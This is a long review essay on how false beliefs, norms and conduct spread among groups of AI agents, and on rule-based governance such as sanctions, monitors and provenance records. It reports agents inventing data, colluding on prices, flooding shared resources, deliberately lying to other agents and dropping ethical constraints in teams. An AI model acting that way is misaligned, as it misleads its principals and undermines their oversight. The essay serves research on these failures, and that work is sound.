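# Mechanism design, checks and balances, and epistemic contamination in systems of many AI agents

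## What drift, contamination and institutions mean in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a language model, that takes actions to complete a task rather than only answering questions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool (a web search, a file edit, a command), observes the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another, so agents that run side by side with no link between them do not form one. Ten copies of one model count as ten agents if each has its own context, meaning the text it is working from.

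Agents affect one another through messages, but also through shared memory, files that several of them edit, and resources they compete for. Competing for resources requires no communication. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Cutting off messages therefore does not isolate agents. In a simulated market in the same paper, agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public price board after the researchers removed every direct channel.

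The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely designed them to work together, except in coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. Agents that serve different employees can still interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

### A false figure among ten agents

In a hypothetical case, a research team asks ten agents to maintain a report on home batteries and the code that produces its numbers. Two agents read sources and record findings in a shared notes file, three write and run the code, three draft the text, one reviews changes, and one merges approved changes into the published version. A laboratory test measures a yearly capacity loss of 4.1 per cent, but the agent that reads the result mistakenly writes 1.4 per cent in the notes.

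A coding agent copies 1.4 per cent into the program. The report assumes that owners replace a battery once it has lost a fifth of its capacity, so the program gives a life of about fourteen years instead of the roughly five years that the correct figure would give. A drafting agent puts fourteen years into the summary. The reviewer compares the text with the code and the code with the notes, finds that they agree, and marks the figure "confirmed". A week later, the agent that made the slip opens the notes to write about warranties and finds its own number marked as confirmed. No agent lied, but only one opened the source, and its error now appears in the notes, the code and the summary.

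Something close to this happened in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

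*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measures how often agents report false notes as fact. Agents whose only source was the shared memory asserted a lone false entry as fact in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model family. When the memory also held a true entry, 15 per cent of answers gave the false value alone. That share rose to 42 per cent when there were three or more false entries and one true one. The set-up is harsher than the battery case, where the coding agent could have opened the laboratory test, though it might not have chosen to.

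### Drift of belief, of norms and of conduct

Drift is a gradual movement of a group's beliefs, norms or conduct away from the truth or from what its principals want. Here, "belief" means whatever an agent asserts and acts on, whether or not it has an inner life.

In the battery report, the group's belief about capacity loss has drifted. Suppose the reviewer's habit then spreads, and agents come to use "confirmed" to mean that the notes, code and text agree, rather than that an agent opened the source. A norm has then drifted too, which is worse than the false figure because it will let the next false figure through as well. Conduct drifts when the agents begin to act differently, for instance by merging changes without review because review never finds a problem. Conduct can also go wrong without any false belief, as it did when agents flooded Anthropic's job queue.

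Researchers use "drift" to mean different things. Reid and colleagues use "shared-understanding drift" for both invented facts and a slow change in how agents interpret their instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) use "agentic alignment drift" mostly to describe conduct: agents that each behave well alone settle into collusion when they interact repeatedly. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) use "epistemic drift" for a danger that badly aligned agents pose to the knowledge people share.

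### An unsettled term

Epistemic contamination is the spread of an unfounded belief from one agent to others, which then treat it as established. An unfounded belief can still be true. If the first of ten agents guessed 4.1 per cent without opening the laboratory test, and the guess was correct, the group would still be contaminated, because the other nine could not tell the guess from a figure read from the test.

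"Epistemic contamination" has no agreed definition, and most authors use "contamination" for something narrower, often within a single agent. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) uses "session-level contamination" for a false premise that enters early in one conversation and that the model later repeats as fact. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) is about contamination of one agent's memory, where a wrong entry spoils many later answers. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) covers several agents, but the contamination it studies starts as uncertainty in the PDFs, spreadsheets and slides that the agents take in. Work closer to the ten-agent case tends to use other terms, such as "cascade misinformation" in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for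 LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and "collective hallucination" in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

There is also a substantive disagreement about whether somebody has to plant the falsehood. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies fabricators who deliberately plant falsehoods through messages and fake web articles. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines a memory that an agent writes for itself, finds contamination with no adversary present, and concludes that a defence aimed at adversaries does not limit it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes one way this happens. When an agent condenses its notes, it drops the hedge around a passing remark and later obeys the remark as settled fact. This happened with all five models in the study. The battery slip was also unintentional, and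 a filter for hostile messages would not have caught the 1.4.

### Institutions, and what mechanism design adds

The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions in 1990 as the rules of the game in a society, and distinguished them from organisations, which are players. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, with Sue Crawford, proposed a more detailed grammar of institutions, which Pierucci and colleagues apply to AI. In this grammar, a shared strategy states who does what and when, as in "agents that enter a figure in the notes link its source". Adding "must" before "link" makes it a norm. Adding a consequence as well, such as "or else a guard rejects the entry", makes it a rule in the full sense. A guard is a program that blocks a proposed action if it breaks a rule. For a group of agents, then, the institution covers who may do what, who checks, what is recorded and what follows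 a breach.

Anthropic's researchers give examples from human institutions. Courts discount testimony from interested parties, sellers with bad reputations lose business, and peer reviewers look for faults in an author's work. These institutions change which claims people benefit from making and catch some of the errors that result from trusting the wrong source, but they don't make any individual a better judge of truth.

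Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules so that agents pursuing their own objectives produce the outcome the designer wants. In the simplest version, given by Pierucci and colleagues, an agent's payoff is u(a) when everyone's actions together are a, and the institution subtracts a sanction S(a) for breaking the rules, which changes the payoff to u(a) − S(a). If every agent complies and the most that any one of them could gain by breaking the rules is Δu, then a sanction larger than Δu makes breaking them a loss. Compliance is then a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent does better by changing only its own behaviour.

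Suppose that the reviewer in the battery case saves effort worth 2 by not opening sources. A sanction of 3 outweighs that gain if every skipped check is detected. If only half are detected, the expected sanction is 1.5 and the reviewer gains by skipping, so the sanction would have to exceed 4 to deter it. The inequality in *Institutional AI* omits the probability of detection, although the paper lists monitoring among the things an institution needs. The paper also describes compliance as each agent's dominant strategy, its best choice whatever the others do, but the derivation shows only that compliance is best when the others comply. All ten agents could still settle into not checking.

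A more basic limit is that the agent that wrote 1.4 instead of 4.1 did so by mistake, so there was no incentive for a sanction to remove. A reward for checking might still have led another agent to open the source. Honest errors mainly call for rules about which agents see what information and what record must accompany a claim.

### Safety in the rules

*Institutional AI* (January 2026) is the fullest statement of the proposal to put safety in the rules around the agents. It argues that training can leave a model with goals its developers did not intend, that a capable model may override its instructions under pressure, and that agents which pass every test alone may still collude. In the terms of Ostrom's grammar, training and prompts supply norms without the "or else". The paper therefore places enforcement outside the model, in what it calls a governance graph. Each agent has a public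 standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. A machine-readable manifest lists the prohibitions and what moves an agent from one standing to another. An "Oracle" checks the logs of actions and messages for breaches, a "Controller" applies the sanctions, and a permanent log records these events for audit. The paper presents this system as a complement to training and tests it on price collusion in a simulated Cournot market, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

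They also claim that the graph scales better. To verify agents one by one, a developer must check each agent and then each pair for bad interactions. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The graph, they say, needs checking only once, however many agents there are. This seems to overstate the graph's advantage. Checking it means confirming that sanctions exceed what an agent can gain by a breach, and that gain may well depend on which agents take part and how many. The Oracle must also detect the breach, and in the battery case every entry in the log looks proper.

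In the position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for limiting agents' abilities and set out a research agenda. Each agent should have a narrow, legible scope, and no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once. In the battery team, the agents that read sources could write only to the notes. Hyland and colleagues accept that this design gives less general capability per unit of computing, and that a single agent may do better where a task needs one unified context or a long chain of reasoning. They also warn that a coordinating agent with access to everything would bring back the all-powerful single system that the design was meant to avoid.

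The Australian report is more practical and considers who can impose rules at all. An organisation that runs every agent can impose any rule it likes. Where several organisations share a platform, each governs its own agents under agreed terms, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. For drift inside one organisation, the report suggests re-checking facts against an outside source and keeping provenance records, which show where each file or claim came from and what was done to it. According to the report, punishment is unlikely to help much because agents' identities are transient, so dismissal and liability do not deter them. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on sanctions. The philosopher Christian List raised a similar worry when he spoke to Franklin and Rachman (2026) for *Q&A*, saying that a court can strip a corporation of its assets, but it is unclear what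 the equivalent would be for an AI system.

### Fixing the model instead

A simpler answer is to build better models. An agent that copies numbers correctly and opens the source before writing a constant into a program needs no governance graph. Rules also take time and money, and when the checker (whoever or whatever judges another agent's output) is itself a model, a rule works only as well as that model does.

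There is evidence for this view. Giovanny and colleagues fed false premises to three models, and one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, adopted none in 500 sessions, though the test covered only ten cases. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that installing a simple prior belief can move an agent anywhere between readily accepting what its peers tell it and never accepting it. Reid and colleagues, although interested in controls, cite a study of a three-agent pipeline in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure. Training can also improve behaviour in cases it doesn't cover. Anthropic's alignment researchers found in 2026 that training Claude on documents about the constitution they wrote for it, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like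 this material. Training on dilemmas similar to the test had mostly improved the score on that test.

By contrast, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, held the model fixed and compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, in a simulated consultancy and a software team. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents with a narrow piece of the task dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on that result and suggests diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, which giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent.

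In one Anthropic experiment, the facts needed for a decision were split among four agents, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5, among the company's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100 per cent. The best model therefore closed most of the gap but still lost about 15 points when working in a group. In another experiment, swarms of agents built a computer game. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference to the results, while the generation of the model made a large difference. This is weak evidence against institutions, because the roles were only lines in a prompt, which Ostrom's grammar would class as norms at most.

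The battery report probably needs both remedies. Even the best model in the coding agent's place could not tell from the notes alone whether the correct figure is 1.4 or 4.1. It needs a link to the laboratory test, which a rule can require, and the disposition to follow that link, which depends on training. Anthropic's researchers think current models lack this disposition, because all the models they tested understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence but do not act on it unprompted.

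An experiment could separate the two views by testing groups of older and newer models, each with and without enforced rules, on the same tasks and budget, alongside a single agent that holds all the information. If the benefit of the rules shrinks towards zero as the models improve, there is little case for most of the rules. If groups of the newest models still do worse than the single agent, and rules close the gap, better models alone are not enough. Final answers would be a poor measure, because Mazhar and colleagues found that some failures appear only in the step-by-step record. The runs would also have to be long. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, not how hard it is to get the agent to give it up.

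## How false beliefs and bad norms spread from agent to agent

After one agent wrote 1.4 per cent instead of 4.1 in the battery notes, the false figure spread through ordinary work. Other agents used it as a premise, passed it on without its source, stored it in shared files and retrieved it from them. The reviewer then counted their agreement as confirmation, which did the most to entrench the error.

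### Counting one report five times

Suppose an agent starts out 10 per cent confident that the yearly loss is as low as 1.4 per cent, because most batteries it has read about lose more. It then finds a note that gives 1.4, and such a note is four times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of four, raising them from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9. The probability is now 4/13, or about 31 per cent, so the agent should still think the figure is probably wrong.

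If five agents relay the note, an agent that mistakes the relays for five separate measurements multiplies the odds by four for each one. The odds become 1,024 to 9, and its confidence rises to 99 per cent. Even two relays counted this way raise it to 64 per cent.

The correct factor for a pure relay is one. An agent that copies the note sends the same message whether the true loss is 1.4 or 4.1, so its message adds no evidence beyond the note, and confidence should stay at 31 per cent. An agent that opened the laboratory test before repeating the figure would deserve a much larger factor. The two messages can look identical, so the reader cannot know which factor to apply unless a provenance label travels with the claim.

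### Cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a group can settle on a false belief even when no member makes a reasoning mistake such as double-counting. In their model, people in a queue take turns choosing between two options, each initially equally likely to be the right one. Each person has a private signal, which in this example is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees the choices of the people ahead but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

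The first person follows their own signal. The second follows theirs if it matches the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose the first two people choose the same option. The third knows that the first choice reflected a real signal and that the second probably did too. If the third person's own signal points the other way, it cancels the first choice, but the second choice is still evidence for that option, so the third person copies whatever their signal. Everyone behind can work this out, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third choice and copies for the same reason. From here on the queue is in a cascade, and private signals no longer affect anyone's choice.

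The first two people both choose wrongly with probability 0.195, which is the sum of 0.3 × 0.3 (both get wrong signals) and 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 (the first gets a wrong signal, and the second gets a right one but follows the first after a coin toss). They both choose rightly with probability 0.595. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they choose differently, so their evidence cancels out and the third person decides as if they were the first. About 25 per cent of cascades are therefore wrong, since 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25.

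A longer queue does not lower that share, because a cascade has almost certainly begun by the tenth person, and the thousandth adds no information. The queue does barely better than one person with one signal, who is right 70 per cent of the time. If eleven people voted on their private signals without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right 92 per cent of the time.

The three economists stressed that cascades are also fragile. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a modest piece of public information can overturn it. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that wrong cascades do not last forever if people can sometimes receive arbitrarily strong private evidence. An agent that opens the laboratory test has roughly that kind of evidence.

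### How the label changes the reception

The cascade model assumes that agents reason carefully. Language models also react to things that should matter less, such as the format of a claim. Giovanny and colleagues presented the same ten false claims (such as that 1 + 1 = 1, or that John Adams was the first US president) in different formats. Each conversation began with four truthful turns, followed by the false claim in the fifth turn and then ten more questions. The table shows the percentage of answers from the fifth turn on that affirmed the false claim.

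| Presentation of the false claim | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| A chain of reasoning in the user's message | 0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| A paper cited by the user | 0 | 23.5 | 8.0 |
| A retrieved document with a system label | 0 | 68.2 | 15.8 |
| An instruction to treat the claim as true | 0 | 94.0 | 84.2 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for groups of agents. Both cite an academic journal in support of the claim, yet Google's Gemini model affirmed the claim almost three times as often when it seemed to come from the system rather than from the user. Relaying a claim can likewise make it seem more authoritative without changing its content. A number that begins as one agent's hasty reading can be copied into the project notes and later marked "confirmed".

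These were conversations with a single model, so they show how one agent responds to a claim, but not what a group then does with it. The last row may also measure obedience more than belief. Gemini's 23.5 per cent for a cited paper is uncertain because it fell to zero in a small rerun with more randomness in the model's answers. The rate for system-labelled documents stayed high in the rerun.

About a quarter of the Gemini conversations that adopted the falsehood did not return to the truth within the fifteen turns. Of those that did, 85 per cent later returned to the falsehood.

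### Documents persuade more than conversation

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* studies the full cycle in which agents write, store and retrieve a false claim. One agent, the fabricator, promotes an invented claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. In each round, an agent searches a simulated web, reads its neighbours' latest messages and consults its private memory, then accepts the claim, rejects it or stays uncertain. Honest agents that accept it publish supporting articles, which the others can find in the next round. The researchers liken the outcome to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

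Ten models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the 540 claims when asked on their own. After ten rounds of interaction, the share of honest agents that accepted the claims ranged from 34 to 96 per cent, depending on the model and on who could message whom.

The researchers tested each channel separately on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by switching the others off. Acceptance of the claim reached 85 per cent with web search alone, 27.5 per cent with conversation alone and 6.6 per cent with private memory alone. With all three channels on, it was 84.4 per cent, no higher than with search alone. Agents picked up the claim mainly from articles, and their conversations with one another added little. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to spread the claim.

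Some of this acceptance is reasonable. An agent that finds several articles about a new product, and nothing against them, has some grounds to believe the product exists. In 2026, paid services published promotional articles on the real web about a smart wristband that does not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. But the Qwen models also accepted 82 per cent of the claims the researchers classed as impossible, such as claims that contradict a mathematical definition, compared with 98 per cent of highly plausible claims.

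Misinformation has milder effects when no agent sets out to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions of fact, common sense and moral judgement for up to five turns. The number of agents that had read a false passage ranged from none to all three. The researchers compared each debate with a baseline in which three copies of the model answered separately, with the same number having read the passage, and the majority answer won. Without such a baseline, a debate can look robust merely because two correct agents outvote a misled one.

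Reading a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages mostly lowered it by 6 or fewer. When one of three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than voting without debate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate when it ended in a vote. When two or all three had read it, debate was often more accurate, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote. However, debate among three agents that had read the passage was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not.

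The misled agents spread their answer by disagreeing more often and by speaking last. When an agent without the passage disagreed with a misled one, it switched to that agent's answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. Others adopted the misled agents' answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when the misled agents spoke last and in at most 17 per cent when they spoke first. True beliefs can also spread. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced between 48 and 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas misleading one agent produced only about a quarter of the loss from misleading all three.

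Warnings helped more in one study than in the other. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. Under voting, this recovered up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. In the Mandela-effect study, a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered honest agents' acceptance of the false claim only from 84 to 80 per cent. The difference may be because the first warning was about a particular text and the second was general advice, though Qwen3-8B may also be too weak to use the advice. Correcting the specific claim worked better than the reminder. Articles refuting it lowered acceptance to 57 per cent, and a correction sent to every honest agent lowered it to 28 per cent.

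### After the source has gone

Even if the agent that misread the battery test had left the project on the first day, the summary would still have contained the fourteen-year figure. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent introduces false information deliberately. Five agents each see part of a story in which characters move an object from place to place. No agent sees every move, but their combined reports are enough to work out where the object ends up. The agents exchange reports, discuss them for three rounds and vote privately. In a paired version of each story, one of the two agents that know of the final move lies about where the object ended up.

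Across 120 stories and three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), the other four agents reached a majority for the true location in 72.5 per cent of runs without a liar and 14.2 per cent of runs with one. This drop somewhat overstates how gullible the agents were. They settled on the liar's answer in about half of the failed runs. In the rest, they reached no majority for any location, which may be reasonable when a witness reports a later move that nobody else was in a position to see.

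About 85 per cent of the final gap between honest and deceived groups appeared as soon as the agents read one another's reports, before any discussion. Discussion then pushed each group further in the direction it already leaned. Majorities for the truth rose by 11 points in the honest runs, and majorities for the false location rose by 16 points in the deceived runs.

The researchers also traced statements back to the reports they came from. The three agents that had not seen the final move mentioned the liar and the honest witness about equally often, but by the last round 71 per cent of their statements endorsed the liar's answer and 25 per cent endorsed the honest witness's. Among agents relying on only one of the two reports, the false report had by then passed through an average of 2.7 links and the true report through 1.3. Like the battery team with the laboratory test, an agent at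 the end of such a chain is reading one account of another account.

In a further test with GPT-5.5 alone, the liar left after filing its false report. The remaining four agents found the truth in only 37 of 120 stories, and across all 120, 197 honest agents still endorsed the false location in the final round. When the departing agent filed nothing useful instead, the other four found the truth in 93 stories, so they had enough evidence without that agent. When the liar stayed, its story spread further, but the outcome changed only a little.

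The Mandela-effect study also found that false beliefs persisted after it removed the fabricator halfway through. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one point at every level of plausibility. This test covered only two small models. Together, the two experiments suggest that removing the source of a false belief does little once other agents believe it or their files contain it.

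Yan and colleagues also brought three outsiders into the discussion, agents that had seen none of the moves. Majorities for the false location fell by 90 per cent, but majorities for the true location fell as well. The newcomers doubted both reports about equally, so the group ended up uncertain rather than wrong. When people will act on a report, uncertainty may be better than a wrong answer, but someone still has to find the right answer.

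### How a group acquires a bias that its members lack

Agents arrive at a meaning for "confirmed" in a set of notes by adjusting to one another. No test can settle what the word should mean in the way a laboratory test can settle the battery's capacity loss. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of language-model agents develop shared conventions in a simple matching game, and that a group can come to favour one option even when its members, tested alone, favour neither. In a 2026 follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello, Baronchelli and colleagues studied how this depends on the number of agents.

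In each encounter of the game, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group. To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, the researchers measured each model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

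Testing a single agent with an empty memory misses the source of the group's bias, because it shows the agent's first choice but not how it reacts to a mismatch with another agent. Suppose agents with an empty memory choose word A or word B with equal probability, but choose A 60 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Suppose too that a pair keeps any word it has matched on. On the first try, the two agents match on A a quarter of the time, match on B a quarter of the time and otherwise mismatch. After a mismatch, they match on A with probability 0.36 and on B with probability 0.16, and they repeat this until they match. The pair ends on A about 60 per cent of the time, although neither agent preferred A when tested alone.

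A small lean toward one option affects the outcome more in larger groups. A group of three can settle after a few chance matches, before the lean shows. A group of a thousand takes longer to agree, so chance fluctuations even out and the lean adds up over many encounters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no preference between "White" and "African" when tested alone. But groups of three settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72 per cent, groups of a hundred in 98 per cent, and groups of a thousand in practically every run.

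For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term covers agents that leave state k when they interact, and the second covers agents that enter it. The equation is deterministic. Full agreement on either word is a resting point, and for most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable. Sometimes agreement on the other word is also stable, and then the starting position determines where the group ends up. Every agent starts with an empty memory, so the starting position and the result are always the same.

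Besides creating new biases, interaction strengthened preferences that agents already had and sometimes reversed them. Agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly identical tendencies across four models, yet groups converged on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a thousand copies of the same model will behave.

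It is uncertain how far this carries over to working teams. The models are now old, every group consisted of copies of one model, and the game rewards only matching. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, bias still grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals occur there too. In the battery team, one meaning of "confirmed" requires opening a source, which takes work, while the other requires only comparing two files, which takes hardly any. If agents that disagree about the word lean even slightly towards the easier meaning, a large team would be more likely than a small one to adopt it. The naming game does not test this, because both words take the same effort to use.

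### How far newer models resist

Anthropic reports the most encouraging result. In its experiment, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scouts report on overlapping parts of that world. One of them lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, false ones eventually contradict honest ones, and an ideal listener would work out which scout to ignore. As the rate of lying rose, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models did better in all four scenarios, but Anthropic tested only its own models.

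This improvement looks less general when compared with the other experiments. GPT-5.4 Mini affirmed none of the falsehoods in the experiment by Giovanny and colleagues, but GPT-5.5, a later model, accepted half of the invented claims in the Mandela-effect study after ten rounds with a fabricator. Claude Opus 5 accepted 40 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35 per cent. The open models in that study accepted between 68 and 95 per cent, so there is some progress. Acceptance rose from 85 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 94.5 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter version, so size alone did not bring that progress. In the moved-object stories, Grok-4.5 went from the best of the three models when every agent was honest to the worst when one agent lied.

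Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the agents could check a claim against. Any model has learned in training that George Washington was the first US president, and can check claims against that. Such knowledge doesn't always protect it. When Giovanny and colleagues gave a shortened version of their test to GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, it answered that 1 + 1 is 1. In the lying-scout test, the listener lacks prior knowledge but can compare the false reports with honest ones. In the Mandela-effect study, it has neither, because the only articles on the simulated web that mention the invented item are by the fabricator and the agents it has convinced.

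The deceiver's skill also matters. In the main Mandela-effect runs, the fabricator and the honest agents used the same model, so stronger listeners faced stronger writers. When the small Qwen3-8B was the fabricator instead, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10 per cent of claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 31 per cent, compared with 47 and 52 per cent in groups that had the same communication pattern but used one model throughout. The comparison is rough because the mixed groups saw only 100 of the 540 claims, but it suggests that better models may be both harder to fool and better at writing convincing falsehoods. The moved-object experiment may overstate how easily models are fooled, because it ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more might have helped them spot the lie.

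Making agents more suspicious in general would not solve the problem. Anthropic's researchers point out that an agent that trusts less will also dismiss a lone colleague who holds the decisive fact, a problem that hidden-profile tasks measure. The better models in the scout test appear to use contradictions to decide whom to trust, which works only where contradictions exist. The battery team has none, because every later mention agrees with the first error. A second agent that read the test separately, before seeing the notes, would have put 4.1 next to 1.4 and given the reviewer a contradiction to investigate.

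## Rules on who may tell whom what, and when

Whoever runs the battery team can require a second, separate reading of every source. They can also decide which agents hear from which others, what record must accompany a claim, and what may enter the shared notes. Each of these rules slows the team down or keeps some agent from something it needs, and researchers have long disagreed about when such rules are worthwhile.

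### Judging alone before hearing others

Suppose agents misread one figure in fifty and the battery report needs 200 figures. With one reader per figure, about four wrong figures enter the notes, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If two agents read every source, each before seeing the other's answer, they disagree on about eight figures, and someone can reopen those sources. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same figure only once in 2,500 figures. The rule requires 200 extra readings and adds some delay. Both readings must also happen before either answer enters the notes, because a second agent that has already seen 1.4 there may simply repeat it, as the followers in a cascade do.

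Experiments on people give mixed evidence about how much harm early sharing does. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence made people's estimates less diverse without making them more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that group estimates improved when people exchanged them through decentralised networks, where no one person has outsized influence.

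An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the true yearly loss is 4 per cent and five agents estimate 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, for an average of 5. If every agent moves halfway towards that average, the estimates get closer together but the average stays at 5. If the two agents that were right stay put and only the other three move, the average falls to 4.8. If all five instead move halfway towards a prominent agent that estimated 9, the average rises to 7. Influence therefore helps when the most accurate agents move least, and does harm when everyone follows a badly mistaken agent. A designer can prevent the second situation by choosing who hears whom, but has less control over which agents keep their original estimates.

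Having agents judge alone is no use when none of them has enough facts. In Yan and colleagues' moved-object stories, more than 75 per cent of the votes were "unknown" before the agents communicated, and no group had a majority for the true location. After the agents read one another's reports, about 62 per cent of the honest groups had such a majority.

### What silence costs

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a task, now called a hidden profile, to study this problem. Every member of a group receives a set of shared facts, which favour the wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, which point to the right option when the group combines them. The members don't know which facts are shared.

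Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four agents choosing where to evacuate people. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. On these shared facts, North Hill looks worst. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts means little alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, leaving North Hill. The battery team would have the same problem if one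 agent knew that the laboratory ran its test in unusual heat and another knew how much heat speeds up ageing.

People do badly at pooling information that is divided among them. In the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to human groups, 12.5 per cent of answers were right before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60 per cent when people had all the facts from the start. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covers twenty-five years of such studies. Yan and colleagues summarise it as finding that groups favour shared information and their earlier judgements, and that the amount of unshared information members mention predicts decision quality better than the amount of discussion.

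Groups of agents show the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks and found that groups answered correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7 per cent. The best groups, using Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 per cent. Those models are at least a year old, but Anthropic's 2026 version of the task, which split facts among agents, suggests that only the strongest models have improved much. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

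Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in groups of four.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

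The last row shows that the agents can use the facts once they have them. They fail because they don't bring the facts up. A summariser can only repeat what somebody has already said, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 so little. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) proposed a more active helper, which would work out what each member knows that the others don't and encourage them to share it.

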